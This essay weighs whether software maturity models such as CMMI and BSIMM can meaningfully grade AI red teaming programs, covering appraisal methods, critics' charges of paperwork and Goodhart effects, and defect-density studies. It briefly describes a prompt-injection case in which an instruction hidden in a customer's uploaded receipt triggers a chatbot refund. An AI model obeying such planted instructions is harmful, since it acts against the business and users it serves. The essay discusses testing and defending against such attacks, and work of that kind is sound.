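# Can maturity models grade AI red teaming programs?

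## What maturity models and AI red teaming are

A maturity model rates how developed an organization's practices are, usually in ordered levels. To move up a level, an organization adopts a defined set of practices, and outside examiners check that it carries them out. Maturity models took hold in software engineering and have since spread to software security and the management of AI. One example from software security is BSIMM, a recurring survey of the security activities firms carry out.

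AI red teaming means attacking or probing an AI model or product to find harmful or insecure behavior. Leading AI companies do it before they release models, and smaller firms copy them. But customers and regulators have no easy way to tell a good red team from a poor one. A maturity rating might let them tell the difference, depending largely on how such ratings work.

### The ladder in CMMI

The best-documented maturity model is Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI). It began when the US Air Force asked the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center at Carnegie Mellon University, for a way to judge whether bidders on defense contracts could build software competently. Watts Humphrey set out a framework in *Characterizing the Software Process* in June 1987. Three months later, Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues (1987) turned it into a questionnaire in *A Method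 for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors*.

The questions were all yes-or-no, such as whether each software project had a designated software manager. A project reached level 2 with yes answers to at least 80% of the level 2 questions and at least 90% of a starred subset. For level 3, the same percentages applied to the level 2 and level 3 questions together, and so on up to level 5. The thresholds were arbitrary, according to a footnote. A trained team visited each bidder, normally for at least three working days, and asked for supporting material for the yes answers that decided the result. The team then averaged the levels of the projects it had looked at to get the organization's level.

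Humphrey and colleagues based their method on two assumptions: that the quality of software comes largely from the quality of the process that produced it, and that past experience is a good predictor of future performance. Both are plausible, but neither is obviously true of every kind of work. The method also came with a warning that it might not fully suit small projects.

A fuller version, the Software CMM, followed in 1991, according to ISACA's *CMMI Updates Take Performance Improvements to the Next Level*. By 2002 the Software Engineering Institute, with Department of Defense sponsorship, had combined several such models into *Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), Version 1.1*. A company, the CMMI Institute, now owns the model, and its *CMMI Adoption Guidance* (2026) includes an optional view for AI.

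The 2010 edition, *CMMI for Development, Version 1.3*, divides the work of building products into 22 process areas, such as project planning and verification, and assigns each area a level from 2 to 5. The table lists one practice for each level.

| Level | Name | What work looks like | A practice at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial | Ad hoc; success depends on capable individuals | None required |
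| 2 | Managed | Each project follows a plan | Staff check commitments against those in the project plan |
| 3 | Defined | Projects share the organization's standard processes | A project adapts the standard process under written guidelines |
| 4 | Quantitatively Managed | Managers control important steps with statistics | A project sets a numerical quality objective and analyzes data on selected steps |
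| 5 | Optimizing | The organization uses its data to improve the processes themselves | Staff trace the causes of a shortfall, change the process and measure the effect |

The current edition adds a level 0, "Incomplete", below these, as CMMI Institute's *CMMI Levels of Capability and Performance* shows. CMMI Institute's *CMMI Technical Report* (2026) counts 24,246 approved appraisals from 2020 through 2025. Of the appraisals in 2025, 75% were at level 3 and 24% at level 5. Organizations choose which level to attempt, so these figures are a poor guide to software firms in general. But a buyer comparing two suppliers picked at random from that year's appraisals would find them at the same level about six times in ten, and the rating could not then distinguish them.

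*CMMI for Development* requires processes that cover the listed practices but sets no performance targets, so an organization can reach level 3 without hitting any particular defect rate or delivery date. At levels 4 and 5, an organization must also measure its performance against its own objectives. The document still presents maturity as "one way of predicting general outcomes of the organization's next project". A buyer who relies on the level is therefore using a description of the organization's processes to predict its results.

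### One level or a profile

A staged model gives the whole organization a single level, while a continuous model scores each practice area separately. CMMI comes in both forms. Its five maturity levels are the staged form, and the continuous form in the 2010 edition scores each process area from 0 to 3.

The choice affects what a reader can learn from the result. To hold maturity level 3, an organization needs the top score in all 18 process areas that belong to levels 2 and 3. If a company has the top score in 17 of them but a score of 1 in verification, which covers checking whether work products meet their requirements, it is at level 2. A company that has mastered only the seven basic areas, and does little else well, is also at level 2, although the two companies' profiles would be very different.

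The single number remains in use because it makes comparison easy. *CMMI for Development* acknowledges that profiles allow a fair comparison only when organizations choose the same areas. For red teaming, the detail lost in a single number could be serious, since a team might be excellent at finding flaws but work for a company that rarely fixes them.

### How an appraisal assigns a level

An appraisal is a formal examination that assigns a level based on interviews and documents. The current manual costs $350 for a year's access, but the Software Engineering Institute's *Standard CMMI Appraisal Method for Process Improvement (SCAMPI), Version 1.1* (2001) is public and describes the basic procedure.

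The appraisal team and the sponsor first agree on which projects and process areas to cover, and the organization gathers evidence in advance. For each practice in each sampled project, the team looks for the traces it would leave if people followed it. The handbook's example is a work breakdown structure, which splits a project into tasks so that staff can estimate its size. The most direct evidence is the breakdown itself, with its revision history. Minutes of the meeting where staff drew it up are indirect evidence. The team also needs what the handbook calls an affirmation, which is a statement from people involved, such as an answer to a question about how they use the breakdown. Interviews are compulsory. The Software Engineering Institute worried that relying too much on documents would make an appraisal look like a "paper review", and that relying too much on what people say would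 make it neither objective nor repeatable.

The team then grades each practice in each project as fully, largely, partially or not implemented. It combines these by consensus into a grade for the organization and decides whether the organization satisfies each goal of each process area. The organization must satisfy every goal to get the level, but it doesn't need the top grade on every practice. Ask the CMMI Appraiser (2025), a practitioner's blog, likens today's top grade to an A on a college paper and "largely met" to a B, given when some projects were weaker than others or a piece of evidence was thin. An organization can have some Bs and still get its level.

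So assigning the level looks mechanical, but the result depends on many earlier judgments. A rating is valid for up to three years, according to the CMMI Institute's introduction to appraisals.

An appraisal's result depends on which projects the team examines as well as how it grades them. Under CMMI Institute's *CMMI Appraisal Random Sample Generation Policy* (2025), a computer system draws the sample of projects, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best work. The lead appraiser may reject the first two samples but not the third. The appraiser must request the draw 35 to 60 days before the examination, so the company has some weeks to prepare the chosen projects.

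### From scoping to retest

The term "red team" comes from military war games. In cybersecurity, it means people with offensive skills who try to break into a system as a real attacker would, on behalf of its owner. The term is used more loosely in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes testers who learn what a model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly with different strategies until it does. Participants at a CSET workshop in December 2024 acknowledged that the field had no established best practices.

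A red teaming program is the ongoing organization around such tests, including staff, scope, reporting and fixing the problems testers find. A retailer, for example, might be about to release a chatbot that answers customers and can issue refunds.

The work begins with a threat model, which sets out who might attack the chatbot, what they would want and what access they would have. The testers also need rules of engagement, which set out what they may touch and how. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists where the concern is psychological harm, and chemists or virologists where it is help with weapons. The retailer must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product. CSET warns that testing the model alone will miss failures that come from its connections to other services. Such a test would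 miss, for example, a refund triggered by a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's uploaded receipt.

The testers then attack the system and record what worked and how often, since the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Someone ranks the findings by severity. The report goes to the engineers who can act on it and to any other companies whose products share a flaw.

AI differs most from ordinary software in how flaws are repaired. A programmer can often close a conventional security hole with a small change to the code, but Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied images doctored to fool image classifiers for over a decade with little progress. The retailer may have to leave the model as it is and put limits around it, for instance by requiring a person to approve large refunds. Finally,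 the testers repeat the successful attacks, with variations, to see whether the limits hold. They need to test again whenever the model or its safeguards change, because the earlier results may no longer apply.

It is hard to say how many real programs do all of this. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none described the preparatory stage before an engagement. Companies publish little about their testing, so programs may carry out some of the missing steps without reporting them.

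### What a grade could be about

People who ask for a red teaming grade may want to know about the model, one test of it, or the program that runs the tests.

A grade for the model would measure how hard it is to make the model misbehave. Red teaming can't supply that on its own, because it can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. CSET complains that people often take a promise to red-team a model "for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards.

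A grade for a single test would measure how thorough the search was, based on how long it lasted, what access the testers had, and which attackers they imitated. CSET would like people to be able to compare tests this way and claim that one system had a better red team exercise than another.

A program grade, which is what a maturity model would give, measures whether an organization consistently runs good tests and acts on the results. It can differ from the other two grades. A careless team may find nothing in a robust model and file a clean report. A skilled team may find dozens of serious flaws in a fragile model a week before launch, but the program still fails if management releases the model anyway.

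### What makes a grade meaningful

By the mid-1990s the US Navy and Air Force were using software assessment scores in contract awards, and critics questioned the value of the scores. In *Empirical Studies of Software Process Assessment Methods*, Goldenson, El Emam and colleagues (1996) used standards from the behavioral sciences to address this question.

One is reliability, which means that independent assessors who examine the same organization under comparable conditions should reach about the same score. Otherwise the score may reflect the assessor's habits more than the organization. The Software Engineering Institute made repeatability a design aim of its appraisal method in 2001, but that doesn't show the method achieved it. Agreement is also not enough, because assessors can agree on a measure that reveals almost nothing about safety, such as the number of pages in a company's safety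 manual.

The score must also be valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A red teaming score should rise mainly with the ability to find serious failures and get them dealt with, rather than with the size of the company or its documentation department.

Goldenson and colleagues suggest that the most important kind of validity is predictive validity, which is how well a score forecasts the later result it is meant to forecast. To test it, researchers collect scores from many organizations and see whether they correlate with a separate measure of how well those organizations later perform.

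For a driver, a process measure records what she does, such as whether she checks her mirrors and keeps to the speed limit, and an outcome measure records the results, such as how many accidents she has over the next 10,000 miles. Microsoft's *CMMI Principles and Values* also uses drivers to explain maturity, with the example that insurers can tell us an 18-year-old man is more likely to crash than a 55-year-old woman. Insurers can do this because they have accident statistics to compare with drivers' age and sex. We can trust a checklist of good driving habits in the same way only after someone has compared it with accident records.

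Outcome measures also have problems. Accidents, for example, are rare, depend on the roads as well as the driver, and happen too late to help someone decide today whether to lend the driver a car. Process measures are available immediately, which is much of their appeal.

In red teaming, a written threat model and a completed retest are process measures. The most important outcome measure is the escaped failure, a serious failure first discovered after release by someone other than the red team. Raw counts are unfair to popular products, which have more users and attract more people looking for flaws, so a comparison has to account for exposure, what the product can do and how hard outsiders search. To test a maturity model, assessors could rate two programs before anyone knows how their products will fare, then check whether the higher-rated program lets fewer serious failures escape over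 the following year, other things being equal.

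## Three views of what a maturity grade shows

People who design maturity models disagree about what a grade shows. Watts Humphrey and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute believed that levels mark real differences in ability. BSIMM makes a more modest claim, that a firm can use the model to compare its security activities with those of its peers. Critics think grades mostly reward paperwork, and some researchers have a similar complaint about AI red teaming itself.

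### Levels as real capability

Humphrey took the idea of statistical control from manufacturing. It means that people who repeat their work in roughly the same way get roughly the same result. Without it, a good result may be luck, and a manager who changes the method can't tell whether the change helped. Humphrey concluded that an organization can't make progress until its process is under control. Curtis, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, compares this to golf, where beginners rarely make the same swing twice in a row and an instructor can't improve the swing until they do.

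Humphrey arranged practices in a ladder of levels because some only work once others are in place. *Introduction to Software Process Improvement* (Humphrey, 1992) calls each level "a necessary platform for the next". At level 2, an organization learns to set realistic schedules and keep to them. That gives its staff enough time to follow a common process, which is level 3. The common process makes measurements comparable across projects at level 4. Comparing how many errors two projects catch in design reviews isn't useful if their staff use "design review" to mean different things. At level 5, the organization uses the measurements to decide what to change. For example, Humphrey's rule of thumb in 1987 was that finding and fixing a bug took one to four working hours by reading through the code, but 15 to 20 by testing. An organization with its own figures could see whether to move effort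 from testing to reading.

Curtis, who helped write the Software CMM, gives an example of what happens when a firm skips a step. Peer reviews, in which programmers check each other's work, are very effective, but they are among the first things a project drops when its schedule is absurdly short. A firm that adopts reviews before it can refuse such schedules is likely to drop the reviews when it needs them most. Curtis says the model doesn't forbid a firm from adopting an advanced practice early, but the risk is that the practice won't last.

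Some of this applies directly to red teaming. Suppose the retailer's testers count any rude reply from the chatbot as a failure in March, but count only threats in June. The failure rate will fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. As Humphrey would predict, the testers need a stable definition of failure before they can measure progress.

In the Software Engineering Institute's *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) accept that disorganized teams sometimes do brilliant work, and credit it to "the heroic efforts of a dedicated team". But they object that the organization can repeat the success only if the same people are available for the next project. This should matter to customers, because they are buying the next product. Similarly, a red team that does excellent work because of one outstanding tester may not keep doing so after she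 leaves.

Humphrey's test for a level 1 organization was to watch it in a crisis. If it abandons its procedures and goes back to just coding and testing, it is probably at level 1, whatever its manuals contain. This is a good test, but an appraiser who visits for a week will rarely see a crisis, so she has to infer from documents and interviews how people would behave under pressure.

Humphrey distinguished capability from performance, which also depends on things no process can control, such as users changing their minds about what they need. A high maturity level should therefore improve a project's odds of success but not guarantee it.

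There was little early evidence for the upper levels. Humphrey's team first tried the framework on about 35 projects in ten organizations. By January 1992, the institute had data from 59 American sites, and none was at level 4 or 5. The sites weren't a random sample, but the descriptions of the top two levels were closer to predictions than to reports. Two years later, Curtis could cite a few examples, including IBM's software group for the space shuttle and a Motorola operation in Bangalore.

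Humphrey later said in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20* that the CMM "is not for the purpose of measuring an organization". He wanted to motivate people to think about how they worked, and he thought it was a mistake to keep making the model more precise. He also describes an early assessment of a military software site. The colonel in charge acted on the findings and was promoted to general. Over five or six years, his six or seven successors did nothing with the improvement plan. The plan worked while someone followed it, so Humphrey is fair to present this as a success for the method, but the improvement depended on one officer, and maturity is supposed to end that kind of dependence.

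### A yardstick for comparing firms

In *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, McGraw, Chess and Migues instead set out to learn what companies with large software security programs actually did. They studied nine, including Google, Microsoft and Wells Fargo, and included only activities they had seen at least one of them carry out. They listed 110 activities, which they called "actual practices" to distinguish them from best practices.

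A firm that uses the model gets a yes or no for each activity. The activities belong to 12 groups, such as training, and each group has three levels that run from straightforward to advanced. Unlike in CMMI, a firm can carry out a level 3 activity without completing levels 1 and 2. One way to score a group is to take the level of the most advanced activity the firm carries out. A firm whose only training activity is at level 3 therefore scores 3 for training, the same as a firm that does all eleven training activities. This makes comparison easy, but a firm can score high in a group while missing most of its activities.

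McGraw and colleagues drew modest conclusions from the scores. Only ten of the 110 activities were common to all nine firms. A firm that lacks one of those ten is an outlier but isn't necessarily negligent, and the authors advise it only to know why it differs. A maturity model for red teaming could work the same way. If eight of nine comparable companies retest after every model update and the retailer doesn't, its managers have good reason to ask why, even if the answer is that their chatbot rarely changes.

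The authors also acknowledged that they were relying on an unproven assumption. They would have liked a common metric to show that software was becoming more secure, but the nine firms had none, so the authors recorded what the firms did and assumed that doing these things made software safer. The firms were convinced of this, and the authors saw no reason to doubt them. The assumption seems plausible to us too, since most people would expect a firm that reviews its code to be safer than one that doesn't. But BSIMM doesn't test the assumption, so a customer who relies on the score is relying on it too.

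Later claims were stronger. By the sixth edition the survey covered 78 firms, and McGraw (2016) wrote in *Four Software Security Findings* that "we know what to do for software security". His evidence included a comparison of the 11 highest-scoring firms with the 11 lowest. All of the top firms carried out nine activities that none of the bottom firms did. But the top firms also had 10,000 developers on average and had run security programs for 6.8 years, compared with 600 developers and 1.25 years at the bottom. Big, long-established programs do more things, and McGraw's comparison doesn't show whether they suffer fewer security failures. A maturity model for red teaming could easily favor large companies in the same way.

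Buyers can also use a maturity model to assess suppliers. Jim Routh, the security chief of a financial clearing company among the original nine, said the shared framework helped his firm when it asked software suppliers for evidence of their security programs. This is a sensible use, but it gives suppliers a reason to raise their scores. Self-reports were a problem even before suppliers had that incentive. McGraw and colleagues noticed that people they interviewed would first call an activity a good idea, then remember trying it once, and finally claim to have always done it. The researchers recommended structured conversations led by an experienced interviewer instead of going through the checklist item by item.

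### The case that grades reward paperwork

Terry Bollinger and Clement McGowan were early critics of the evaluations that the US Defense Department used to rank software contractors. In *A critical look at software capability evaluations* (1991), they examined whether the grades were statistically reliable and concluded that the grading system had such basic flaws that the department should abandon it instead of trying to repair it. Looking back in *A Critical Look at Software Capability Evaluations* (2009), they called the evaluations' 85 yes-or-no questions an "astonishingly sparse data set" for a label that could keep a company from bidding on federal contracts.

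A made-up example shows why having so few questions is a problem. Suppose a level in the 1987 questionnaire has ten starred questions and requires nine yes answers, and a company actually follows nine of the ten practices they cover. If the evaluators get each answer wrong one time in twenty, independently, the company will fail about 35% of the time. A company well above the threshold would be much less likely to fail, but many companies will be near some threshold.

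Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look' [software capability evaluations]*, replied that the institute told evaluators not to base their contract recommendations on the grade. Curtis later explained that the institute trained them to compare bidders' profiles of strengths and weaknesses instead. This is a reasonable defense of the evaluation method, but it doesn't help someone who wants a grade for red teaming, because it amounts to advice not to rely on the grade. Buyers didn't always follow that advice. As Paulk and colleagues admitted, people too often mistook the questionnaire for the model itself.

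By 2009, Bollinger and McGowan had softened their view and saw CMMI as the best available set of "necessary, but not sufficient" constraints for important software. If that's right, a low grade would be more informative than a high one. A red teaming program that never records its findings probably has serious problems, but one that records everything may still be bad at finding flaws.

Bollinger also objected to the comparison with manufacturing, in an argument that Kambic (1992) quotes at length in *Re: SEI Process Maturity Model*, a message to an online discussion group. Bollinger's example was a bakery with many branches, which wants identical bread, so it writes a recipe and checks that every branch follows it. He argued that making new software is design work, in which the product is supposed to be different each time, and that managers who confuse the two will watch the wrong indicators.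 Kambic agreed that the two activities differ, but thought people could trace how defects get into a product in either case. He conceded that the particular maturity model was unproven, but said people had to start somewhere.

Red teaming includes both kinds of work. Repeating a known attack to see whether a fix holds is much like following a recipe, so a written process should help. Inventing an attack nobody has tried is design work, and Bollinger's objection seems much stronger to us there.

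The best-known critic was James Bach, a process specialist at the software company Borland. In *The Immaturity of CMM*, Bach (1994) argued that the model had no formal theory behind it and only vague empirical support. He argued that its success stories could just as well show that people who work together on anything tend to improve. He also thought the model relied too much on procedures and too little on people. He pointed out that no one has written a step-by-step process that lets an ordinary person play consistently good chess, and that software problems are at least as complex.

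Curtis answered that the model was meant to support talented people, and quoted Humphrey's remark that attracting the best people is vital. The model dealt mainly with coordination, because projects full of talented people still fail when the parts don't fit together. As evidence, Curtis cited a growing number of case studies. The institute would have liked a controlled experiment, but few companies volunteered for the control group. Without one, it couldn't rule out Bach's alternative explanation. Researchers have since compared maturity levels with defect rates across many projects, which is a better test than collecting success stories.

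Bach's favorite counterexample was Silicon Valley. He said that Microsoft, Borland and other innovative companies did very well while operating at level 1. Curtis replied that Bach was looking at the survivors. Most of the personal computer software companies advertised in magazines a decade earlier had disappeared, and those that remained were notorious for late releases and defects. Both men have a point, partly because Bach judges success by whether a company invents products people want, while Curtis judges it by whether the company delivers reliable products on time. A red team needs some inventiveness and some ability to deliver reliable work on schedule.

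Bach and Curtis also disagreed about IBM. A member of a government audit team had told Bach that IBM scored high for maturity yet made a mess of a project to modernize US air traffic control. Curtis replied that IBM officials had blamed the trouble on bypassing many of the company's standard processes to meet the customer's unrealistic schedule. If so, the rating described what IBM was capable of but didn't predict whether it would work that way under pressure. But if advocates can say, whenever a highly rated organization fails, that it abandoned its process, no failure can count against the levels. To be useful to a customer, a level has to predict whether the organization will stick to its process, as well as show that it has one. An AI company racing a competitor to release a model will also be tempted to bypass its process.

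Bach's criticism most relevant to red teaming is that organizations start trying to reach the next level instead of trying to improve, which he called "level envy". He also described companies with two processes, a simple official one for show and a richer one that staff follow privately. The official process is then process theater, meaning activity that people perform and document to look diligent but that has little effect on results. An appraiser could give the official process a good grade without learning much about the real work.

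Curtis largely conceded the point about level envy. He recalled executives who kept repeating "Level 5 by 1995!" and then lowered their goal to level 2 or 3 as the date approached. He wrote that once everyone has a stake in the rating, the assessment turns into an audit and "the answers are canned". He blamed the companies, which had ignored the institute's warnings. An article from BCS, a British professional body for computing, makes a similar argument. Its author supports CMMI and had seen it work in companies with thousands of engineers and in one with four, but warns that a company that adopts it to get a rating for its advertising will create a "nightmare bureaucracy".

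So a critic and two supporters of the model agree that it works worst when people want the rating for its own sake. This is a serious problem for grading red teams, because customers and regulators want grades so they can reward good programs and avoid bad ones.

Humphrey thought evaluators could deal with outright deception. Well-run projects leave a trail of change reviews, approvals and meeting minutes, and he believed that people who hadn't done the work couldn't fake one. In the few cases where contractors had tried, the evaluators quickly caught them and then doubted everything else they had heard. But his record would not include any fakes that succeeded. O'Connell (2000), in *Can you trust software capability evaluations?*, was less confident, and described contractors who coached their staff, gave deliberately vague answers and offered unsuitable sample projects. CMMI's random sampling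 now addresses the last of these problems. Faking months of meeting minutes took real effort when Humphrey was writing, but a language model can now draft them in an afternoon.

In a 1999 postscript, Bach called the CMM "useful and benign" as a list of issues to think about, and criticized only people who treated it as a philosophy of good engineering. Bach (1997) also praised Judy Bamberger, who helped write the CMM, for bringing to it a wisdom he couldn't find in its text. A skilled person can get value out of a mediocre checklist, but that value comes from the person, and a grade for following the checklist would not measure it.

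### The same complaint about red teaming

Practitioners have applied the argument to red teams directly. Packt's *Understanding the illusion of control*, a passage on measuring security red teams, warns that climbing the levels of a vaguely understood maturity model may be counterproductive, "especially when it comes to red teaming". A standard model can create an "illusion of control", a phrase Bach had also used about the CMM. A manager whose team moves from level 2 to level 3 may conclude that the company is safer, even though the level doesn't reflect what attackers are learning or how fast the company's products are changing, both of which affect its safety. The passage advises teams to keep measuring, but to adapt the model to their own work and never treat it as the goal. This is a practitioner's judgment, and the passage offers no data to support it.

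Research on AI red teaming supports the worry. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six publicly described exercises, on systems including GPT-4, Claude and Bing Chat, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that people used the term "red teaming" for very different activities. In some exercises, members of the public spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while in two others testing lasted six or seven months before release. A customer who learned only that a company had red-teamed its model couldn't tell which of these had happened.

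All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led the company to hold back its model. A company can often reduce a risk enough to justify release, but outsiders couldn't check whether these companies had. Only three exercises produced public examples of the harmful behavior, and the companies often left out the details of their fixes. Feffer and colleagues worry that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as an assurance without saying what it found or fixed. They argue that offering red teaming as the answer to every safety concern verges on security theater, or measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

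Feffer and colleagues drew their evidence from public documents, and the six exercises date from 2023 or earlier, so it may understate what companies did in private and what they do now. They also report that in all six cases, red teaming uncovered harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They therefore object to the assurance people draw from red teaming, and don't suggest that companies stop doing it.

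An advocate could use these findings to argue for a maturity model. Humphrey described level 1 organizations as ad hoc, places where people defer or forget problems instead of solving them, and much of what Feffer and colleagues found fits that description. The advocate could also cite their proposal, a list of questions for teams to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which attackers they are imitating, what would count as success, and who is responsible for each fix. Feffer and colleagues also call for work on rubrics to evaluate red teaming plans. We think the advocate's argument is strong for reporting and follow-up, where the main failing is that nobody has to do them. But a rubric may lock in poor practices if people write it before they know which ones work. Humphrey had a related worry in 1992, when he wrote that software was changing too quickly for any fixed criteria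 to stay valid for long.

Grading may also change what people tell the red team. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. An engineer who knows of a shortcut in the refund system might mention it to a colleague who wants to fix it, but she has less reason to do so if the finding could lower her company's grade.

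Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object more broadly in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They regard red teaming as an exercise in critical thinking, and complain that the AI industry has reduced it to hunting for flaws in finished models. The practice descends from military teams that questioned plans. After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, for instance, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to start before development begins, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. At the retailer, such a team might have asked whether a chatbot should issue refunds. Testers who receive the finished chatbot two weeks before launch are unlikely to get a useful answer to that question.

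An appraiser would probably find this hard to grade. She could confirm that the meeting took place and that someone wrote down the objections. But she would have to understand the product about as well as the team does to judge whether the objections were good or whether the team missed a better one. If a rubric gives credit for the meeting, teams might hold more meetings without raising better objections.

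Majumdar and colleagues still want companies to have a process for tracking what their red teams find, ranking it by risk, fixing it and checking that the fixes don't cause new problems. Without this, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also suggest that organizations start by mapping their current activities to look for gaps, which is close to what BSIMM does for software security. An appraiser could check all of this from records, but would still need to find out whether the fixes worked.

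### How a target stops being informative

The paperwork charge is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The popular form of the law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This happens because people under pressure to raise a number will look for the easiest way to do it, which may do little to improve what the number was supposed to show.

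Suppose someone designing a rating scheme plans to use the number of tests a red team runs. At first this is a sensible choice, because nobody has any reason to inflate the number, and teams with more time and skill tend to run more tests and find more flaws. A researcher who compared companies would probably find that the number of tests was a rough guide to the quality of the team.

The retailer's team has 400 hours before each release. Inventing and trying an original attack takes four hours, and one in twenty of these attacks uncovers a serious flaw. The team therefore tries 100 attacks and finds about five serious flaws.

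The scheme's top level is then changed to require 10,000 tests per release. The team can't invent that many attacks, so it spends 200 hours on a tool that rewords old prompts and checks the replies, and the other 200 hours on 50 original attacks. The tool runs 9,950 reworded prompts and, let's assume, finds nothing new. The team now reports 10,000 tests, a hundred times as many as before, but finds only two or three serious flaws instead of five.

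The number of tests now misleads anyone who uses it to compare teams, even though every team reports it truthfully. A rival that keeps using its 100 original attacks will get a lower grade while finding twice as many flaws. Once every ambitious company has bought a similar program, they will all report 10,000 tests, and the number won't distinguish them.

The example understates the value of automation, since a reworded prompt sometimes works where the original failed, and a good program might find flaws that people would miss. But the program earns credit toward the target whether or not it finds anything.

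To define a test more strictly, the scheme would have to specify whether one prompt repeated ten times counts as one test or ten, and how to count a conversation of twenty messages. Humphrey noticed the same problem with lines of code per month, a common measure of programmers' productivity, which could vary more than a hundredfold depending on what people chose to count.

Counting flaws instead of tests doesn't solve the problem either, because testers would have a reason to look where flaws are easiest to find and to report one flaw as several. Even without a rating scheme, Feffer and colleagues saw some testers with limited time keep probing the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and leave harder areas alone. Rewarding a low number of flaws would be worse, because it would give testers a reason to stop looking.

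Humphrey wrote in 1987 that companies must not use process data to compare projects or individuals, because the data become less reliable once managers judge people by them. He was thinking of managers inside a company, but his reasoning applies equally to customers who choose between companies by maturity level.

Measurement can still be useful despite Goodhart's law. The damage a target does depends on how much easier it is to raise the score than to do the work. Humphrey claimed that contractors couldn't fake the evidence a well-run project leaves, which meant, in effect, that doing the work was the easiest way to get the grade. If that were true of red teaming, a grade could stay reliable under quite a lot of pressure to raise it.

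### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about what people should want from a grade, but much of it depends on facts that researchers can check.

Humphrey's view is right only if organizations at higher levels have fewer failures, at least on average and among organizations that do similar work. If they don't, BSIMM could still describe what firms do, but customers would have little reason to care about the score. A link between levels and failures wouldn't prove Humphrey right, because large and wealthy organizations might have both higher levels and fewer failures for other reasons.

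Humphrey thought trained evaluators had no difficulty seeing through paperwork, while O'Connell and Bach thought companies could manage what evaluators saw. One way to check is to compare the security practices that hospitals report with the data breaches they later suffer. If practices on paper protect patients' records no better than no practices at all, a grade based on documents deserves little trust.

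The method might also work for software but fail for AI models. Humphrey starts from work that people can repeat with roughly the same result, but an AI model can respond differently to the same prompt, and its developer may replace it within months. Majumdar and colleagues admit that even the practices they borrow from cybersecurity may not transfer. However, a maturity model grades the team and its habits, which could be more stable than the AI model it tests.

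Finally, some people would rather measure a red team's performance directly, for instance by planting known flaws in a system and counting how many the team finds. If such tests are practical and hard to game, they would make much of the argument about process unnecessary. A process grade might still be useful for what the tests leave out, such as whether the company fixes the flaws its team finds.

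## Whether higher CMMI levels go with fewer software defects

If Humphrey was right, organizations at higher levels should make software with fewer defects. A defect is a flaw in the specification, design or code that stops the software from working as intended. Researchers usually divide the number of defects by the amount of code to get a defect density, because otherwise a firm would look worse for writing more software.

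Three groups of researchers have published defect figures for several levels. *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (Diaz and Sligo, 1997) compared 34 projects in one Motorola division. *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter) studied 7,545 defects in a large system that one firm built over 20 years. *The impact of process maturity on defect density* (Shah, Morisio and Torchiano, 2012) compared 61 projects from a consultancy's records, and *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality* (Shah, 2014) gave the averages for each level.

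| Level | Motorola: defects per million lines | One firm: estimated share of users' defects that were severe | 61 projects: defects per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No data | 80% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 890 | 68% | No data |
| 3 | 411 | 54% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 205 | 39% | No data |
| 5 | 126 | 26% | 11.7 |

The columns measure different things, so figures are comparable only within a column. All three columns show declines as the CMMI level rises, but at very different rates. At Motorola, defect density was 86% lower at level 5 than at level 2, while among Shah's projects it was only 16% lower at level 5 than at level 1.

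### Motorola's projects

The Motorola projects came from the company's Government Electronics Division, where about 350 engineers developed software. Every quarter, each project scored its own activities from 1 to 10. A project's level was the highest at which it averaged at least 7 in every required process area.

Diaz and Sligo counted a problem as a defect only if it escaped the phase of work in which someone introduced it, such as a design mistake that nobody noticed until coding. Suppose designers make 100 mistakes and reviewers catch 75 before coding starts, leaving 25 defects. If the reviewers catch 85 instead, which was the division's minimum standard, defects fall by 40%, to 15, although the designers made just as many mistakes. Catching mistakes early is useful because late repairs cost more. But testers might have caught those ten extra mistakes before delivery anyway, in which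 case customers would notice no difference.

The study's main weakness is that the projects rated themselves. Most were also unfinished, so more defects could still turn up. Motorola was running two other improvement programs at the time, one to reduce errors and one to cut development time tenfold. Diaz and Sligo acknowledged that maturity level didn't account for all of the improvement.

Diaz and Sligo also reported that projects at level 3 were about 20% less productive than projects at level 2 and had a smaller speedup over older projects. Reporting such an awkward result makes their other findings easier to believe. They blamed the number of new procedures that level 3 imposes all at once, and concluded that level 3, now by far the most common goal, was the least beneficial one an organization could set.

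### One firm's climb from level 1 to level 5

Harter and colleagues had better data. Appraisers from outside the site assigned the levels, the customer audited the defect records, and users found 1,355 of the defects after delivery. The software was an inventory management system of 7.7 million lines. The firm rose from level 1 to level 5 while building it, though it slipped briefly from level 3 back to level 2 in the thirteenth year.

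The researchers estimated how likely a defect was to be severe, meaning that it crashed the system or broke an important function. For a typical product, they estimated that 80% of the defects users found were severe at level 1, compared with 26% at level 5. Among defects found before delivery, the estimated share fell only from 64% to 53%.

A falling share of severe defects is an improvement only if the total number of defects isn't rising. If a product has 80 severe defects and 20 minor ones, 80% of its defects are severe. If only the minor defects increase, to 228, the severe share drops to 26%, but the product is worse. Harter and colleagues relied on earlier research, some of it their own, which found that defect rates fall as maturity rises. If that was also true at this firm, severe defects fell faster than minor ones.

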